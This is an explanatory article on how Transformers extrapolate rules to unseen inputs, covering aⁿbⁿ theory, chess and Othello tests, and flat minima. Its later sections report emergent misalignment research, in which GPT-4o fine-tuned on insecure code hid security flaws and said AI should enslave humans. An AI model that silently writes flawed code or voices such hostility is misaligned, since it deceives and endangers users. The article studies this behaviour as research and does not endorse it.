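| Finite automata | number of states, c | 2c − 2 is enough |
| One-layer C-RASP class | largest integer, T | order T² is enough |
| Two-layer class without constants | T and number of heads, K | T^O(K) is enough |
| C-RASP₊ | size of the program | exponential, sometimes necessary |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | size of the program | no computable bound |

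### How well do the theorems match trained Transformers?

All these theorems assume that the true function belongs to the class and that the learner is ideal. Chen and colleagues' learner needs every string up to the required length. Separating the two rules about 1s would require about 4.5 quadrillion labelled strings, and the learner would then have to search through all simpler programs for one that fits.

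Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, relax both demands for fixed-precision Transformers. The learner draws weights at random until a network fits a random sample of training strings. They describe the disagreement between the learned network and the true one as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Let C be their upper bound on the length of its longest path. Training on strings shorter than C gives no guarantee about longer ones. Training on strings of length C gives a guarantee, but it takes on the order of sᶜ strings, where s is the number of symbols, because few random strings follow the whole path. Training on strings s times as long cuts the required number by a factor of at least sᶜ/2, which is more than 500,000 with two symbols and C = 20. The guarantee limits the error rate on random strings,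 so a network could still fail on a few particular ones.

Henry and colleagues also trained Transformers by ordinary gradient descent and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. As the theory suggests, making the training strings longer could greatly reduce how many were needed, and more complex target functions required longer strings and more of them. Network size made little difference. They counted only runs with perfect training accuracy. Their bounds contain constants too large to predict a useful training length for a real model.

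Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of C-RASP itself in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP, and trained Transformers on 125 such languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed almost perfect up to length 500 on the languages in C-RASP, and dropped soon after length 50 on the others. The language of strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa is in C-RASP, but the very similar language made of ab and aabb is not.

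However, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate by accuracy on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initialisations until five had fitted the training distribution perfectly, and the main results show the best of the five for each language. Since even the best runs failed outside C-RASP, this selection strengthens the evidence that Transformers fail there. But an ordinary run may do worse than the best one, which weakens the evidence for success inside C-RASP.

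Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that in practice, networks that generalise from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, always get worse at some greater length. They suggest this may be partly because perfect generalisation requires infeasibly long training strings.

### Why rule-breaking prompts are different

After 129 a's and one b, the right completion is 128 more b's if the rule holds for every n. The theorems assume that it does, since they start from a true function defined on strings of every length. A long string is then a new input to a function that the shorter strings already reveal.

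No continuation of bbaab is in the language aⁿbⁿ. In the set-up of Chen and colleagues, the learner sees this string labelled "not in the language", and every string that begins with it has the same label. From enough labelled strings, the learner would learn to recognise aⁿbⁿ perfectly. But since it would reject every continuation of bbaab, it would have no basis for preferring one to another. Program A, which balances the letters, and program B, which only adds b's, are both compatible with what it has learned.

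Suppose instead that the learner must learn a function that returns the next letter, and sees only valid strings. A training string with 129 a's rules out a cap of 128, but no valid string of any length distinguishes A from B, so the length the theorem requires is infinite.

The choice then depends only on the simplicity preference, which favours B. Once the text contains a b, program A needs two comparisons in C-RASP. It writes b if there are more a's than b's, and a if there are more b's than a's. Program B needs only the first comparison, so it is shorter in C-RASP, as it was in Python. The third condition of the RASP-L conjecture therefore fails for A, because a shorter program fits the training data and gives different answers elsewhere.

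Taken literally, the idea that Transformers learn the shortest program predicts B, but most of the ordinary Transformers that Reizinger and colleagues trained don't follow B. The test is harsh because Zhou and colleagues proposed the idea for tasks with one right answer at each step, whereas in aⁿbⁿ several continuations are possible until the first b.

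## Does the problem arise in chess models and large language models?

Chess, like aⁿbⁿ, has exact rules, so researchers can still say which prompts have probability zero. But the training data come from real games, and the networks are far larger than those in the earlier experiments. Large language models are harder to study this way, because nobody can list the texts that their training source could have produced. Researchers instead take models with similar losses and compare them on new tasks, or fine-tune a model on one narrow task and examine its answers to unrelated questions.

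### Chess positions with too many queens

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a Transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose a chess move. The model takes a single position, written as a short line of text, and outputs a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves. The training label for each position is the best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess program.

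They started with about 528 million positions from online games and removed about 2.5 million in which a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. After the filtering, these positions have probability zero under the training distribution.

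A network could fit the remaining positions perfectly and still fail on the removed ones. For example, it might compute the squares attacked by one enemy queen and ignore any others. This shortcut doesn't increase the loss, because no training position has a second enemy queen. But with two enemy queens on the board, the network might move its king into check, which is illegal.

The table gives the percentage of positions in which the network made a legal move, and how often its move matched Stockfish's. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. The last row uses artificial boards on which White has 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone king.

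| Positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| In-distribution test set | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| OOD puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

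A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random pick from the 1,968 outputs would be legal about 1.5 per cent of the time. The network's four illegal moves on the OOD puzzles all involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king. In the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece on the board, the network moved legally.

Move quality held up on the puzzles and fell sharply elsewhere. Part of the fall comes from scoring moves by whether they match Stockfish's first choice, since a puzzle usually has one good move but an ordinary position may have several. The in-distribution test set has the same disadvantage, however, and the network still matched Stockfish almost twice as often there as on boards with extra pieces.

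On the boards with knights and rooks, the network did about as well as a player choosing legal moves at random. By a rough count, White has between 50 and 80 legal moves there, so a random legal move would be in Stockfish's top ten about 12 to 20 per cent of the time. The network's moves were in the top ten 13.8 per cent of the time. This score may understate its skill, because with so many attackers several moves may win equally fast.

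The 88.8 per cent for Chess960 is less impressive than it looks. The player to move has at most 20 legal moves at the start, only about 12 of them common, and a random pick among those 12 would be in the top ten 83 per cent of the time. The network also pushed one of the same two pawns in 695 of the 959 starting positions, regardless of the pieces behind them, while Stockfish pushed one of those two in 267.

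In full games of ordinary chess against weakened versions of Stockfish, 99.92 per cent of the network's moves were legal. The three researchers suggest that promoted pawns may explain the illegal moves, because they made 0.29 per cent of the positions OOD. But if the network errs on such positions 2.8 per cent of the time, as it did on boards with extra pieces, these positions account for only about a tenth of the illegal moves. Most of the others probably came in familiar kinds of position. The perfect scores in the table are consistent with this, because a network with an error rate of 0.07 per cent would make no errors on a test of 2,000 positions about a quarter of the time.

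Even so, the network followed the rules on OOD boards far more reliably than Transformers follow R1 on aⁿbⁿ. To complete bbaab, a network has to write an a after a b, which it has never done in training. On a board with three queens, each queen moves as it always does, and the network has had plenty of practice with pairs of rooks and knights. The chess positions are more like the bracket languages, where a network only has to close a bracket as usual and Transformers reached 98 per cent.

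Chess also differs from aⁿbⁿ in that every board has a right answer, because the rules and Stockfish still apply to the positions that the filter removed. Since the study reports results for a single network, it shows that ordinary training can produce a network that extrapolates the rules of chess, but not how often training with other seeds would do so.

### Does a network use the board it has learned?

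Othello is a simpler game than chess, in which two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Kenneth Li and colleagues made it a standard test in 2022 with Othello-GPT, a Transformer trained only on lists of moves. They edited the network's internal record of the board, in some cases to positions that no legal game can reach, and its predicted moves mostly followed the edited board. This suggests that the network uses its record of the board even for positions absent from its training data. It doesn't show what the network would predict after an illegal sequence of moves, because the researchers edited the network's internal activity, not the prompt.

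A 2024 analysis cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found a collection of separate heuristics in an Othello network instead of a coherent model of the board. The 2025 paper also introduces a test called the inductive bias probe, which starts from a supposed world model that assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the state is the position of all the discs. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 examples, and look at its predictions for other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

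The examples don't determine the label of a new board, so accuracy can't be measured. But a network that extrapolates from the board should give the same label to two move orders that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. Vafa and colleagues score each tendency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The table compares networks trained to predict Othello moves with untrained networks of the same design.

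| Network | Top move is legal | Same board, same label: untrained, trained | Different boards, different labels: untrained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.30, 0.68 | 0.93, 0.73 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44, 0.56 | 0.68, 0.61 |

The trained Transformer almost always makes a legal move, yet by this measure it relies on the board no more than an untrained one. Its errors do have a pattern, since its predictions for two different boards were more alike when the boards allowed the same next moves (0.46 on the second scale) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks extrapolate from the set of legal moves more than from the board itself.

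One reason may be that a Transformer rereads all the earlier moves at every step, so it can work out what it needs for the current move without assembling a complete board in one place. Predicting moves over the full game does require the whole board, since two boards with the same legal moves now will usually allow different moves later. Next-token prediction thus determines what the network must be able to work out, but not where or in what form it stores the result.

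The probe doesn't show that the networks lack information about the board. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to say which player had more discs. A Transformer that had first learned to predict moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. The pretrained Transformer also did better on two similar tasks.

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each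 of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

A planet's path contains almost no information about its own mass, so it isn't obvious that the network should have learned about forces. When searching for a law, the researchers allowed for this by including two force readings from each test path in the fine-tuning data. Within a path, the force then changes only with distance.

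They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about ten force readings from each of five solar systems and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about today's language models.

### The same function with different parameters

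The probe relies on fine-tuning, which introduces another ambiguity that Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability. Two networks can give the same output for every possible prompt, including bbaab, and still respond differently to the same further training, because fine-tuning changes the function only indirectly, by changing the parameters.

A very small network is enough to show this. It has two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and each weight is a product of two parameters:

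f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

In network P, all four parameters are 1. In network Q, u₁ is 10, v₁ is 0.1 and the other two are 1. Both networks compute x₁ + x₂, so they agree on every input. Suppose we then train both, in tiny steps of gradient descent, on one example where both inputs are 1 and the target output is 3. Each step changes a weight in proportion to u² + v², which is initially about 100 for Q's first weight and 2 for the other three weights. P ends up with weights of 1.5 and 1.5, while Q ends up with 1.98 and 1.02. Both fit the example exactly. But for the inputs 0 and 1, where both output 1 before training, P now outputs 1.5 and Q outputs 1.02.

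Liu and colleagues found differences of this kind in language models trained to fill in masked tokens. They generated text from a random grammar, so they knew the minimum loss was 3.196. After training, they froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to identify hidden grammatical symbols in a sentence. The adversarial version in the table had an extra training objective meant to make this classifier less accurate without raising the loss. The look-up table stands for a model that represents a sentence only by the correct probabilities.

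| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has a perfect loss and the lowest accuracy on both tasks. Ordinary training therefore produces representations that contain more than the probabilities the network has to predict. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had levelled off.

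Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly, which they measure by adding up the loss's second derivatives. A low total indicates a flat minimum. The adversarially trained network had a total of 19.3, against 8.0 for the ordinary one, and its accuracy on a third task was 5.5 points lower. Network Q's minimum is likewise much sharper than network P's, although both compute the same function.

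They also prove that training tends towards flat minima. A language model's loss stays above zero even at its minimum, so each batch of examples still moves the parameters, most strongly in the directions where the loss is steepest. Over many steps, these movements take the parameters along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones. The proof assumes a very small learning rate and a network that starts exactly at a minimum.

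Larger networks also found flatter minima. As network size grew at almost constant loss, the total fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. Reizinger and colleagues report a difference of 10 per cent after fine-tuning, which appears to be this accuracy gap. But the gap was measured with linear classifiers on frozen networks, so it is evidence more about representations than about fine-tuning.

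Liu and colleagues study a simple case, a one-layer Transformer that fills in a missing bracket in strings with equally many opening and closing brackets. It could memorise the answers with random features, or use two neurons to compute the difference between the two counts. They prove that the flattest solution computes the difference. If the output layer is then retrained on n random strings, which needn't be balanced, the network gives the correct difference for all strings with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. This is encouraging for rule extrapolation, but it requires those extra examples, and it doesn't establish how the network would complete a prompt like bbaab.

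### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning also raises the original question of how a model will behave on prompts that its training data leave out. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer whose code had a security flaw that the answer did not mention. On new requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

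Its behaviour also changed in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

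When the earlier sum over prefixes is taken over the fine-tuning data, the prompt "hey I feel bored" has weight zero. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise unchanged can therefore have the same fine-tuning loss as a model that has become generally hostile.

Unlike a network trained on aⁿbⁿ from scratch, which has no earlier answer to bbaab, GPT-4o already had a good answer to the bored user before fine-tuning. Surprisingly, fine-tuning changed that answer when it could have left it alone. The starting model is therefore part of the inductive bias, along with the architecture and the optimiser.

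Betley and colleagues ran controls to find out what in the data causes the change. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. They suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers. This fits the second control, where only the request differed.

The effect depends strongly on the format of the question. When the researchers asked for answers as Python code, every model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, and the effect was strongest for questions that resembled the training prompts. A test with ordinary questions can therefore miss a change that a differently worded prompt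 would reveal.

### Narrow and general solutions

Researchers have since reproduced the effect in many models and looked for the narrow solution that fine-tuning does not seem to produce. According to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. They found the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters. It also appeared when they trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a tiny add-on that changes a layer in a single direction and leaves the original parameters frozen.

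Soligo and colleagues then compared a general solution, in which the model becomes broadly harmful, with a narrow one, in which it becomes harmful only on the training topic. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. According to the summary of the argument in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), different fine-tuning sets lead to a shared internal representation of general misalignment, and this solution is more stable, has a lower loss and had more influence on predictions in pretraining.

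Programs A and B have exactly equal losses. If the general solution has a lower loss, the case is slightly different, because even a small difference in loss pushes training towards that solution. The difference may arise because fine-tuning makes only a limited change to the model. A model with unlimited capacity could write the same insecure code either way, but a small change may fit the examples better if it acts on something the model already represents, such as a harmful character.

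Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules to search for a narrow solution. They looked for runs with an equal or lower training loss but clearly less misalignment, and found none. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, so a narrow solution could exist that this kind of search doesn't find.

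Some of the change may come from catastrophic forgetting rather than a choice of rule. A model trained on one narrow kind of answer can lose some of its earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. Even the most upvoted answers led to some misalignment, though the most downvoted led to more. Lost safety training can't explain all of the misalignment, because Betley and colleagues also found harmful answers in a model that had been through pretraining only. They had to put their questions inside code because the model otherwise answered everything with code.

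What the model learned in pretraining also seems to affect how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this on small synthetic tasks by varying how much of the pretraining data showed the misaligned version of each task. For a hard task, increasing this share raised the ratio of misalignment elsewhere to misalignment on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the ratio stayed around 0.3 regardless of the share.

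Surface features of the examples can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model's misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again. The apparent resistance had come from the length of the answers, not their content.

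The explanation remains open. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for treating the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data, without invoking human-like personalities, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes how broadly the effect generalises as still contested. The second paper also reports that the measured rate changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers. Most of the rates above rely on language models as judges, so differences between studies are hard to interpret.

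### What carries over from toy grammars

The table compares these cases with aⁿbⁿ, where researchers know which prompts have probability zero and have compared networks with nearly equal losses.

| Case | Prompts that the training data leave out | Comparison at nearly equal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | known exactly, from the filter | none, a single network |
| Othello and planets | not the issue, since the test uses new tasks | none, but next-token predictions are nearly perfect |
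| Liu and colleagues' networks | not the issue, since the test uses new tasks | yes, to within 0.01 |
| Emergent misalignment | everything outside the fine-tuning set | partial, and the general solution may have a lower loss |

The mathematical argument applies wherever someone can say exactly what the training data leave out, as with the chess positions and with fine-tuning sets that a developer can read in full. In pretraining on web text, strange prompts are rare rather than absent, so only the weaker argument about models close to the minimum loss applies. Language models trained from different seeds are far from that minimum, so when two of them answer an odd prompt differently, the reason may be that neither has fitted its training source very well.

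The percentages and the ranking of architectures don't carry over. The difference between aⁿbⁿ and chess suggests that the result depends heavily on whether a prompt requires something the network already does in training. Small networks trained on the same ambiguous data with different seeds can also split into two groups that follow opposite rules, so a study of one large network can't show whether other runs would have followed the opposite rule.

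The word "rule" is partly an analogy when applied to language models. R1 is a precise condition that a program can check, whereas "write insecure code" and "be harmful" are researchers' descriptions of two kinds of behaviour. Other descriptions, such as "give careless answers" or "ignore the user's interests", would fit the same examples. The same ambiguity exists in aⁿbⁿ, where a different first rule defines the same language, but there researchers can list the alternatives and work out where they disagree. For a model trained on web text, nobody has a complete list of the rules that fit its data.
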